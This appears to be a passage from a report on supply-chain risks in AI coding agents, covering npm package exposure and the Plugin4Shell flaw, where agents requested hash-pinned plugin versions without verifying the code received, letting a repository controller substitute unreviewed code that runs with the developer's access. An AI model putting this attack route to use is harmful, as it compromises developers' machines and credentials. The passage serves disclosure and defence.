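Coding agents increase the exposure because they install so much software. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, cites Bloom's estimate that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages, which was vulnerable to hijacking but had not necessarily been hijacked.

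### The pinned version that nobody compared

Plugin4Shell, a flaw that the security company AIR disclosed on 17 September 2026, involved an even simpler omission. Marketplaces for coding agents can review a plugin and then pin the reviewed version by recording its hash, so that users always get the same code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would treat it as the reviewed version.

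The replacement code would run with the developer's access. Trent (2026) adds in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could become malicious without the user doing anything.

The remedy is to compare the installed code with the pinned hash and stop if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI have released fixes, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released one for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. AIR sells a competing plugin marketplace, which it says was unaffected, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, which is harder to accept because the attacks on Amazon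 Q and Cline came earlier.

Red Hat (2026) warned in August that plug-in updates for Claude Code weren't pinned to a version or hash, so reinstalling a plug-in installed whatever code its repository contained at that moment.

An error like Plugin4Shell could also mislead a maintainer tracing a bad patch. If the patch record copied the hash the agent requested, it would list the reviewed plugin even though other code had run. A search by plugin version would then mix tampered runs with clean ones. The record should instead contain a hash calculated from the code the machine actually loaded.
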